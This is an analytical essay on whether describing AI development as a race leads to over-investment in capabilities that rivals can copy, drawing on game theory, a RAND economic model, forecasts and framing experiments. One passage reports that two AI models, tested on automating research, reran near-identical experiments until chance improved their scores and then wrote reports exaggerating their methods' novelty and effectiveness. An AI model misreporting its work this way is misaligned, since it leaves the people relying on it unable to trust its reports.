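# Race framing in AI, and the risk of over-investing in capabilities that followers can copy

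## The argument and the background it needs

Race framing means describing artificial intelligence (AI) development as a competition that the first to arrive wins. Politicians, company executives and investors in the United States have talked about AI this way since about 2017, usually with China as the rival. Critics dispute whether the description is accurate and whether it is wise to act on it. One of their objections is that if rivals can soon copy whatever the leader builds, anyone who pays for a lasting lead will not get one. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) makes this point in half a sentence, cautioning against "over-investment in an expropriable benefit".

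A benefit is expropriable when a follower can take its value, by copying or theft, without paying its creator. Arbel and Tokson based their caution on the potential "commodification" of AI, more usually called commoditisation. This happens when rival products become interchangeable, so price competition removes most of the profit.

Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson, law professors at the universities of Alabama and Utah, argue against using talk of an AI race to justify deregulation. Their greatest worry is that racing makes developers careless about safety, and money is not their main subject. But they also give several reasons for thinking the race metaphor is false. They argue that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing in the space race, because no country could win for good without conquering or disabling its rival. AI knowledge also leaks, so a leader who speeds up may speed up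 competitors too. And AI products show few network effects (the tendency of a product to become more valuable as more people use it), which in other markets have kept customers with the first company to enter.

The sentence about over-investment belongs to the last, economic part of the essay, where Arbel and Tokson grant that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether AI companies will find durable protection from competitors. They name one possible exception, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems and a small lead compounds into a large one. They doubt this would last, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. They also think an American lead is worth having, and would look for it in chip design, advanced lithography, data centres and power generation. So their caution can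 hardly apply to all spending on AI, only to spending on what rivals can copy.

### Four premises and a conclusion

Arbel and Tokson do not lay their argument out in steps. Spelled out, the case against race framing on grounds of cost needs four premises:

1. Race framing changes what decision-makers do.
2. It makes them value being first as if the prize were lasting.
3. Followers can copy AI capabilities quickly, so the prize is short-lived.
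4. Spending for a lasting prize that proves short-lived exceeds what it returns.

The conclusion is that race framing leads to over-investment.

Suppose a company expects a new AI model to earn $1 billion a month until a rival matches it, and nothing afterwards. If the company expects to stay ahead for five years, it can justify spending up to $60 billion, ignoring interest. But if rivals catch up after six months, the model earns only $6 billion. A company that spent $50 billion would lose $44 billion, and would not have made the investment if it had known how short its lead would be.

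Each premise can fail while the others hold. Executives may talk of a race in public but set their budgets by customer demand, in which case the talk doesn't affect spending. Or the talk may influence them by making them afraid of arriving a few months late, without persuading anyone that a lead is permanent. Copying may be slow or incomplete, or the first developer to automate AI research may improve its systems faster than others can copy them. A short lead may still pay for itself if it earns enough while it lasts, or if the data centres behind it keep their value once rivals have caught up.

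If one link in the argument fails, the argument fails, but current spending could still be excessive, because companies can overspend for reasons unrelated to how anyone describes the competition. The conclusion also needs to specify for whom the spending is excessive. Over-investment means spending beyond the level that maximises total benefit minus cost for a stated group, which could be a firm, an industry or a whole society. In the example, the company loses $44 billion, but society may not lose overall, because customers may gain a great deal from the cheap copies.

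### What the money buys

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and it loses that status when better ones appear. Writers on regulation often include potential danger in the definition as well. For example, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses "frontier AI" for highly capable general models that could have dangerous capabilities.

Most frontier models are large language models. They take in text, and often images, and produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The answer depends on the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which commonly has hundreds of billions of them. Training starts with random weights. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the training program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it, repeating this over trillions of tokens.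 Later stages reward the model for good answers and for completing tasks.

Developers spend heavily on this process because it has kept working. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), training on more data with more computing power has steadily improved performance for at least a decade. A developer that wants a better model therefore usually needs more chips, electricity and data than it used for the last one.

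Training a model takes far more computation than using it to produce one answer. By a common rule of thumb, a model with *N* weights that learns from *D* tokens takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations to train, and roughly 2 × *N* to produce each token afterwards. For a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens, training takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴, so the model could give some 30 billion such answers before running it had used as much computation as training it. The gap in cost is wider at the start, because a developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments. A popular model does reach such volumes, and the total cost of running it can then exceed the cost of training. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reach that point after fewer answers because each answer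 uses many more tokens. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

The argument about copying depends on the fact that training is a one-off cost and its result is a file of weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers therefore guard their weights and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download. A follower without access to a leader's weights can still train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, a technique known as distillation.

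### Firms and states

The companies and institutes that train advanced AI models are called labs. The leading American labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. The labs have unequal resources. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu raised through its funding rounds and stock-market listing with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. The US and Chinese governments regulate the labs and buy from them, and the US government also restricts China's access to advanced chips.

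"The AI race" can mean competition among firms or between states, and speakers often shift between the two meanings. The 2023 survey *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* treats a "military AI arms race" and a "corporate AI race" as separate sources of pressure. Firms compete for customers, profit and staff. States want military strength, economic growth and a say in the technical standards that others adopt. In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (2023), the London policy institute Chatham House accepted that a company gains a first-mover advantage by bringing a technology to market sooner. It was less sure that states gain one, because a country that has more AI than its peers may get no net strategic advantage.

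The same event can therefore be a loss in one competition but not in the other. If Anthropic matches a new OpenAI model within weeks, OpenAI loses its lead but the United States doesn't, whereas both lose their lead if DeepSeek matches it. An American official can reasonably care only about the second case, while OpenAI's shareholders have to care about both.

People also disagree about which race is under way. Much of the dispute is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall and colleagues define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Some believe that the first country to build AGI could dominate the world, since it might quickly improve itself into something far more capable. But according to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the US–China race for dominance is largely a fiction, and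 the race to AGI that does exist is mainly among American companies.

China's official documents lend this some support. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry, while the five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring paths towards AGI. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and published plans are weak evidence of what a government intends. Rendall and colleagues cautiously conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

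### How "AI race" became official language

The phrase took hold in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI and make the country a world leader in the field by 2030. The same year, Russian president Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later opened a talk with both statements. His slides (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019, in *AGI*) then listed national strategies, the hunt for research talent, business applications and military uses as different competitions grouped under one name.

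The academic warning came almost at once, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, written in November 2017. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) observed that people were increasingly using the rhetoric of a race, sometimes about weapons and often about AI in general. They acknowledged that research groups in industry were competing for a small pool of talented people, and that states such as China had announced ambitions to lead. They considered the risks of the race narrative alongside those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict, and looked for other ways to describe AI development that might encourage cooperation. Their concern was safety and peace, and the worry about wasted money came later.

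A 2019 article in Foreign Affairs argued that falling behind was less of a danger to each country than the perception of a race, which would push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. Scholars have since grown wary of the term "arms race". Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and found broad agreement that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. Many of these writers prefer "technology race".

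Governments did the opposite. Chatham House cites a review of eight Nordic strategy documents, almost all of which referred to a first-mover advantage. Several states set official targets for their place in international rankings, such as Poland, which aimed for the top ten of the AI Readiness Index. Oxford Insights, a consultancy that publishes an index of governments' readiness for AI, acknowledged in 2019 that such rankings might themselves create a global race for AI. That acknowledgement seems to be missing from the next two editions of its index.

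In the United States the phrase moved from company testimony into policy. Transformer's account starts in 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. It continues through a 2021 national commission with many industry members to the October 2022 export controls on advanced chips. In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to AGI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, describes this as a shift from "a sporadic talking point" to an increasingly institutionalised position.

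A critic of race framing wrote Transformer's history, basing much of it on a paper co-written with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. The history is good evidence of who used the phrase and what they were asking for at the time, but weaker evidence of their motives. The critic acknowledges that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns.

The goal of the race also changed, though officials kept using the same phrase. Officials under President Biden increasingly thought of AGI as the finish line. Under President Trump, several senior advisers doubted that AGI was near, and David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan had the main title "Winning the Race" (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*).

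By 2026 President Trump was using the phrase himself. In a July interview he said that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race" (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. When reporters asked Trump about it the next day at a golf tournament in Ireland, he replied that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

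## What makes a competition a race

President Trump's remark assumes that AI is a competition somebody can win. Strictly, a competition is a race if it meets three conditions:

- It has a finish line, an event that settles the outcome.
- Most of the prize goes to whoever crosses that line first.
- Each competitor does best by going as fast as it can, even if it cares only about itself.

A hundred-metre sprint meets all the conditions for a race. Much of what people call racing meets only one or two, which matters when deciding how much to spend. Spending extra on speed can bring a lasting benefit if there is a finish line and a large prize for crossing it first. Otherwise, a company that spends more to arrive in March instead of September gains only six months. Even when there is a finish line and a prize, a selfish competitor may do better by going slowly, because haste can destroy the prize.

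### Arms races, patent races and markets

An arms race has no finish line. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington research institute, traces the idea of an arms race to the naval rivalry between Britain and other European powers in the late nineteenth century. He describes arms races as attempts to preserve a military balance, in which one side builds and the others match it. The competitors can see who is ahead by counting battleships or missiles. AI has so many statistics, and so little agreement about which matter, that a careful selection can support almost any conclusion. Lewis thinks AI is mostly a business competition, in which revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of success.

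A patent race has a finish line because the law gives one inventor an exclusive right. Some scholars combine ideas from patent races and arms races when they model AI. Hatz describes a 2022 study by Stafford and colleagues that took the security dilemma (one state's precautions look like threats to another) from arms races, and uncertainty and first-mover advantages from patent races.

In an ordinary market, rivals keep improving their products for as long as there are customers, and being early is one advantage among several. Arbel and Tokson consider AI a market of this kind. They point out that users do not all choose the smartest system, because people also care about cost, response speed, style and reliability.

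Four historical cases show that a competition can meet some of these conditions without meeting others. The Moon landing meets all of them, if prestige was what the two governments wanted. After American astronauts landed in July 1969, nobody else could be first, and the Soviet Union never sent a crew. Going fast was dangerous (a fire during a launch rehearsal killed three astronauts in 1967), but a slower programme might have come second and gained very little.

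The atomic bomb is a harder case. The United States tested one in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project. The first test was as clear an event as the Moon landing, but it settled much less because the rivalry continued with hydrogen bombs and missiles. Even a brief lead can be very valuable to a country with an immediate use for it. Four years gave the United States ample time to use the bomb against Japan, though it did not remain the only nuclear power.

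When companies compete to patent a drug, the size of the prize depends on how broad the patent is. A patent usually runs for twenty years from filing and stops others from selling the same molecule, but rivals can look for a different molecule that treats the same disease. Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, reached American pharmacies about ten years after the first drug of its class and went on to outsell it.

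Calling web search a race in 1995 would have been a mistake, even though the prize was large and lasting, because no milestone secured the market for the first company to reach it. AltaVista opened that year. Google opened three years later with better results and has held most of the market for two decades.

### Racing, and having reason to race

AI labs are plainly in a hurry, but Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, treats whether they should be as a separate question in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She imagines chess champions playing hard in a room where every prize is for checkers. Although they are playing chess, they aren't in a chess tournament, so any of them who wants to win something has chosen the wrong strategy.

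The essay's title comes from another image, in which several cities are dragging wooden horses through their own gates, each determined to get one inside before its enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city can't learn what is in its horse from the other cities' haste. Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the need to win to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on any agreement to slow down. Both justifications hold only if speed is in the competitors' interest.

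*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher wrote for the forum LessWrong, begins with a nuclear arms race between two countries. Building weapons lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that builds alone can take 2 from its rival. If both build, neither can take anything. Each cell of the payoff table gives your payoff first and then your rival's.

| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
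|---|---|---|
| **You refrain** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **You build** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

In this case, you gain 1 by building if your rival refrains. If your rival builds, you lose 1 by building too, but 2 by refraining. Building is therefore better for you whatever your rival does, and the same is true for your rival. You both end up at −1, when you could both have had 0 by refraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In a 2023 article for TIME, Grace described the classic arms race as a trap of this kind, in which both sides spend a lot of money without getting ahead, yet either would lose by stopping.

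AI differs, Grace argued there, because the winner may be the AI itself. The LessWrong post turns this into a calculation about superintelligence. Let *p* be the probability that whoever builds it first loses control of it. Winning safely is worth *W*, losing to a rival who keeps control is worth *L*, and loss of control costs both sides the same large amount, *D*. The payoffs are then:

- 0 for each side if neither builds;
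- (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* for a side that builds alone;
- (1 − *p*)*L* − *pD* for a side that pauses while its rival builds;
- (1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2 − *pD* for each side if both build, since each has an even chance of being first.

Suppose winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10, loss of control costs 90 and its probability is 20%.

| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You pause** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
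| **You build** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Speed now harms both sides. Even a country that builds with no competitor expects to lose 10, so each prefers to pause, for purely selfish reasons, if it is confident that the other will too. *The Selfish Moratorium* uses a similar model and also concludes that a halt is no longer a sacrifice once loss of control is bad enough compared with winning.

Building alone beats a joint pause only when *p*, the probability of disaster, is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is 10% with these numbers. At 5%, a country that builds alone expects to gain 5, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. So people who agree about the structure of the competition can disagree about whether to race, because they estimate the danger differently. The post also assumes that the first superintelligence settles everything, which gives the competition a finish line, but the case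 for speed can fail even under that assumption.

The same table supports a good reply to Grace. If your rival is going to build, you get −18 by building and −26 by pausing, so you should build. The other cities' haste can therefore give you a good reason to race, even if their own reasons are bad and their haste is no evidence of what is in the horse.

The reply depends on how sure you are about your rival. With these payoffs, building is the better choice if you think the chance that your rival will pause is below about 44%. The post correctly shows that a greater fear of losing never turns this game back into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear does raise the confidence you need before pausing. If losing were worth −50 instead of −10, you would have to be about 71% sure that the other side would pause. A government that expects to be ruined by coming second therefore needs very good verification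 before it can justify waiting. Grace's argument still supports a narrower claim, that a rival's speed is a reason to seek that verification as well as a reason to hurry.

### Recursive self-improvement as a finish line

The strongest case that AI has a finish line rests on recursive self-improvement, the cycle in which better AI speeds up AI research. Rendall and colleagues note that the cycle could extend beyond software to AI chip design and manufacturing capacity. They think AI coding agents may already be an early stage of it.

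Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to make its research four times faster. The follower needs six more months to reach the same point. In that time the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace. The gap in capability has quadrupled, although the follower is still six months behind on the calendar.

An early lead grows without limit only if progress keeps accelerating. Suppose a follower repeats the leader's path exactly, six months late. If research stays four times faster than before, the gap in capability stays at two years of progress at the old pace. If each advance speeds up the next, the gap keeps widening. If advances become harder to find, it shrinks.

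The leader could also use a temporary lead to stop the follower from continuing. Rendall and colleagues report worries that a superintelligent system could find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such systems, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. In this version of the argument, the race ends when the leader uses AI to coerce the follower. The argument therefore depends on the leader being both able and willing to do so before the follower catches up.

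### RAND's model of a durable lead

A lead might also become permanent through ordinary economics, without force. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, in a world where AI can do any work a human can. The model tracks the gaps between them:

- *x*, the gap in the quality of their AI;
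- *z*, the gap in how widely they use it;
- *h*, the gap in hardware, such as chips, data centres and energy;
- *k*, the gap in other capital per person;
- *y*, the resulting gap in income per person, equal to 0.3*k* + 0.7(*x* + *z*).

All are logarithms, so a gap of 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much. The leader begins with a head start lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Once it has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

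- change in *x* = λ₁*x* + β × (the smaller of *z* and *h*)
- change in *z* = λ₂*z* + ρ*x* − τ × (the excess of *z* over *h*, if any)
- change in *h* = λ₃*h* + μ*y*

The λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. A negative λ₁ means knowledge spreads and the follower catches up; at −0.14, half the quality gap disappears in about five years. A positive λ₁ means better AI helps build even better AI, which is recursive self-improvement. The other terms link the gaps to one another. Developers learn from wider use how to improve their systems (β), and better systems attract wider use (ρ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ), while a shortage of hardware limits use (τ).

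Sytsma examines four regimes, which differ in whether investment responds quickly or slowly and whether hardware is plentiful or scarce. In the simplest regime, where investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, an early lead fades only if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and λ₁ × λ₂ is greater than β × ρ. This means that catching up has to be stronger than the feedback loop between use and improvement.

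In Sytsma's "scaling wall" example, λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The catch-up term, λ₁λ₂, is 0.0625 and the loop term, βρ, is 0.005, so the blocs converge. In the "development flywheel" example, λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. The loop term is then 0.81 and the catch-up term 0.04, so the leader pulls away even though its technology continually leaks to the follower.

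While hardware is plentiful, slow investment only delays the growth of the income gap and doesn't change these conditions. Scarce hardware does change them. It restrains the leader at first, but a richer leader can buy more capacity, learn from running more AI and become richer still. Because of this process, which Sytsma calls a reinvestment loop, a shortage that seems to narrow the gap can end up holding the follower back.

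Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of them, the blocs moved back towards equality. In just over half, the leader was at least a hundred times richer than the follower within twenty years, and 96% of those runs involved self-improving AI. The remaining runs also counted as divergent, but the leader ended up only about 30% richer on average.

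In this model, the length of the head start had little effect on whether the blocs converged. They did so in about 20% of cases, whether the head start was three months or two years. A longer head start did make extreme outcomes more common, raising their share from 46% to 62% when investment responded quickly. Depending on the feedbacks, a two-year lead can vanish, while even a three-month lead can become permanent.

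The percentages are almost no guide to how likely any of this is. Sytsma presents them as a map of the model's behaviour, not a forecast, and they depend largely on the ranges chosen for the parameters. The simulations draw λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so technology improves itself in about five runs out of eight before any other effect is counted. They draw β and ρ evenly from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, while the strongest catch-up possible in the sampled range is only 0.108. Sytsma says there is no empirical precedent for either feedback.

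The model's treatment of copying also rests largely on assumptions. Sytsma sets the upper limit of λ₁ by supposing that automation makes software progress four times faster and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after imitation. Someone who expects fast copying would choose a much smaller fraction. The model also holds the rate of catch-up constant, although followers may try harder as they fall further behind. Sytsma acknowledges that if they did, some runaway gaps would become large but finite.

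Even with self-improving AI, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average, which leaves time for a response. But Sytsma found that self-improving AI made responses much less effective. Once the leader was five times richer, a medium-strength package of restrictions on its technology and hardware prevented the gap in 6% of runs with self-improving AI, compared with 68% without it.

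The model compares whole economies. A country that keeps its lead for these reasons may still have several labs that copy one another every few months, so a lasting national lead would not make any single company's lead last.

### Diminishing returns and physical limits

Arbel and Tokson think self-improvement would make a lead durable only if its returns were exponential. They describe the returns in scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's performance and the computing power used to train it, as log-linear. Each equal step in performance takes several times as much computing power as the one before. If the leader's progress slows in this way, followers will soon catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves.

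Diminishing returns alone do not determine whether progress accelerates, because self-improvement also raises the resources available for research. Suppose each step requires three times as much research effort as the last. If each step also makes research four times as productive, a step that took a year is followed by one that takes nine months, then one that takes less than seven, so progress accelerates. If each step only doubles productivity, the next takes 18 months and the one after that takes 27. The dispute is over whether research productivity grows faster than the effort each step requires, and scaling laws measure only the effort.

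Arbel and Tokson's other objection is that hardware and electricity will run short. They think America's competitors may have the advantage there, citing China's expansion of power generation and its lead in making solar panels. Such shortages are a strong reason to doubt that a software breakthrough could win everything within weeks, but a weaker reason to expect competitors to end up equal. In Sytsma's reinvestment loop, scarce hardware can favour whoever can afford to expand, and if China builds power stations and chip factories faster, the lasting lead might be China's. Physical limits could make the competition a long, industrial one that the first lab to automate research doesn't necessarily win.

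### How close is automated AI research?

A finish line of this kind matters to spending today only if it is near enough to plan for. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concluded that it was very near. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their definition is roughly that a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

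The group's earlier forecasts had moved much less. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised that figure to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

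The main change in November was a new estimate from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In their own model, the chance of such a speed-up by that date had been less than 4%, even on the most aggressive settings.

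Several simple extrapolations then gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Some of these assume no further acceleration from automation, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on a future explosion. METR's figure still affects it heavily, and that figure is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, and if it were 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2 times.

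Epoch AI, a research group, tested a different ability, that of carrying out an entire research project without help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and a strong baseline to beat, but no internet access. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

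After Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by reusing older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then wrote reports that made their methods look newer and more effective than they were. Newer models that had probably learned of the human method during training still didn't fully match it, which suggests that they have trouble carrying out ideas, not just coming up with them.

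These findings can be reconciled because METR estimated how fast a lab moves when people and AI work together, while Epoch tested AI working alone. A tool can speed up research substantially while people still choose the ideas and check the results. An explosion requires AI to take over those jobs too, and Epoch's test is evidence that the two models could not yet do so. However, the test covered a single invention, and both models had successors by the time the results came out. Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress "exceptionally fast". METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

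Ege Erdil, who used to help run Epoch AI, expects a longer wait than Kokotajlo does. In Patel's podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Erdil's earlier reasons for caution, given in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, were that AI was weak at acting independently, at common sense and at routine physical work, and that these might be harder than mathematics or programming. These are good reasons to expect the whole economy to change slowly. They are weaker reasons to doubt automated AI research, which is largely mathematics and programming, although choosing and running a project over months also takes independence. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*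 (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes a position between the two and expects superintelligence by 2030.

Even Erdil's estimate of a 20% chance that AI will automate research within about two years is high enough to affect a government's plans or a lab's budget. But all these forecasts are about timing, and an early date doesn't mean that whoever automates research first will stay ahead.

Some of the people who expect automation soonest doubt that a leading lab could keep its lead. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps its weights, if an American lab built one soon. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government would arrive within a year. He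 also warned that China could steal such a system in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and he wants labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. Without that protection, the first lab to automate AI research could lose its lead to theft within days.

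## Whether calling something a race changes decisions

Calling AI a race may make governments and labs hurry, or people may use the term because governments and labs are already hurrying. The argument about over-investment assumes that the framing itself has some effect on what decision-makers do.

Framing means describing something in a way that emphasizes some of its features over others. A framing effect occurs when people who have the same facts make different decisions because the facts were worded differently. Researchers measure it by randomly assigning people to read one wording or another.

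Suppose a lab's board is deciding how much to spend on a new model. An adviser could call the project "our entry in the race" instead of "our next product", which changes only the wording. A government could promise a large contract to whichever lab finishes first, which changes the reward for speed. Or the board could learn that a rival is three months ahead, which changes what it knows about the lab's position. Any of these might persuade the board to spend more. They usually occur together, so heavy spending by labs that talk about racing is weak evidence of how much the talk affects their decisions.

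### Metaphors for crime and climate change

The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change policy preferences comes from a study about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in Addison, a fictional city. Half read a version that called crime a wild beast preying on the city, and the rest read one with the same statistics that called it a virus infecting the city. About three-quarters of those who read about a beast proposed tougher enforcement. Among those who read about a virus, 56% did so and 44% suggested social reforms, according to Discover's *Is crime a virus or a beast?* Only 3% of the students said the metaphor had influenced their answer, while the vast majority cited the statistics.

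Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran four experiments online. Among 347 people, a single word ("beast" or "virus") was enough to change the proposals. Another 312 people thought of a synonym for one of those words before reading a version without the metaphor. This made no difference, so the word apparently has to describe the crime to have any effect. In the last two experiments, participants chose which aspect of Addison's problem to investigate. The metaphor influenced the choices of 185 people who read it in the first sentence, but not those of 190 who read it in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how readers take in what follows. If they are right, "race" is most likely to influence people when it comes first, as it does in the title of the American AI Action Plan.

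In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) could not reproduce the effect. They pointed out that the original text was full of other metaphors, such as weakened defence systems, that might have reinforced the beast or the virus, and that the original study had no neutral version for comparison. They added a version that called crime a "problem", and wrote versions without the supporting metaphors. In four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, they found no effect of the metaphor. The first three experiments had about a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one, so they made the fourth large enough to detect a small effect too.

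Reading about crime made people favour enforcement, whichever version they saw. Something similar could easily happen with AI. A minister who reads a briefing on Chinese progress may want to spend more whether the briefing calls it a race, a challenge or a trend.

The original team has continued to find an effect. In their 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, people chose from a list of policies, and the metaphor influenced even those who could not remember it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, found the effect again, although general opinion about crime had shifted since then. One word can probably sway an opinion a little, in some texts and at some times, but the large gap in the first experiment is likely a poor guide to what to expect elsewhere.

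One experiment that did use the word "race" is reported in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2017). Participants read one of three versions of a short news article about American efforts to cut carbon emissions, which described a war against climate change, a race against it, or simply the issue of climate change. According to The Conversation, 3,000 Americans took part, and the differences in wording were as slight as "combat" instead of "go after". Readers of the war version saw more urgency and risk than readers of the race version, and said they were more willing to conserve. Readers of the neutral version tended to fall in between.

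Of the three descriptions of climate change that Flusberg and colleagues tested, "race" was, if anything, the least alarming. But an AI race is alarming because a rival might win, and a race against climate change has no such rival. The common phrase "AI arms race" also uses the language of war, so it may have more of the effect they found for "war".

Alarm doesn't always lead to action, either. *The climate battle in America* (Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz, 2025) tested war metaphors on supporters of both American parties. According to Lancaster University, the metaphors raised anxiety most among Republicans, but Democrats were more likely to change their attitudes and become willing to act.

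### Renaming a game

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross found a much larger effect in *The Name of the Game* (2004). They had Stanford students play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for small sums of money. The experimenter called it the Wall Street Game for some students and the Community Game for others. The rules and payoffs were identical, but about a third of players cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two-thirds in the Community Game. The name mattered far more than a player's reputation among dormitory staff, whose predictions of who would cooperate were almost useless.

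Only the name of the game differed, so this experiment isolates the effect of wording. The sample was small, though, and the players were new to the game, so the name was one of their few clues about how others would behave. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues examined that explanation in *Social Framing Effects* (2012) by comparing a Community Game with a Stock Market Game. Players again cooperated more under the community label when neither knew the other's choice, but the effect disappeared when one player moved first and the other could see the move. The name apparently changed what players expected of each other but not what they themselves wanted.

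The word "race" most plausibly affects AI policy by changing what a government expects its rival to do. In the previous section's example, a country that feared losing control of superintelligence did better by pausing if it thought its rival was at least 44% likely to pause. Calling the situation a race could push a government's estimate below that level without changing its goals or its view of the danger. The word should matter less to a government that can observe what its rival is doing.

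### Beating a rival at the expense of profit

People may also overspend because they want to finish ahead of somebody, whatever the prize is worth. In *Competitor Orientation* (1996), J. Scott Armstrong and Fred Collopy asked more than a thousand participants, many of them management students, to choose a pricing strategy for a company. All of them saw how much profit each strategy would bring the company. Some also saw what it would do to a competitor's profit, and more than 40% of these gave up some of their own company's profit to beat or harm the competitor.

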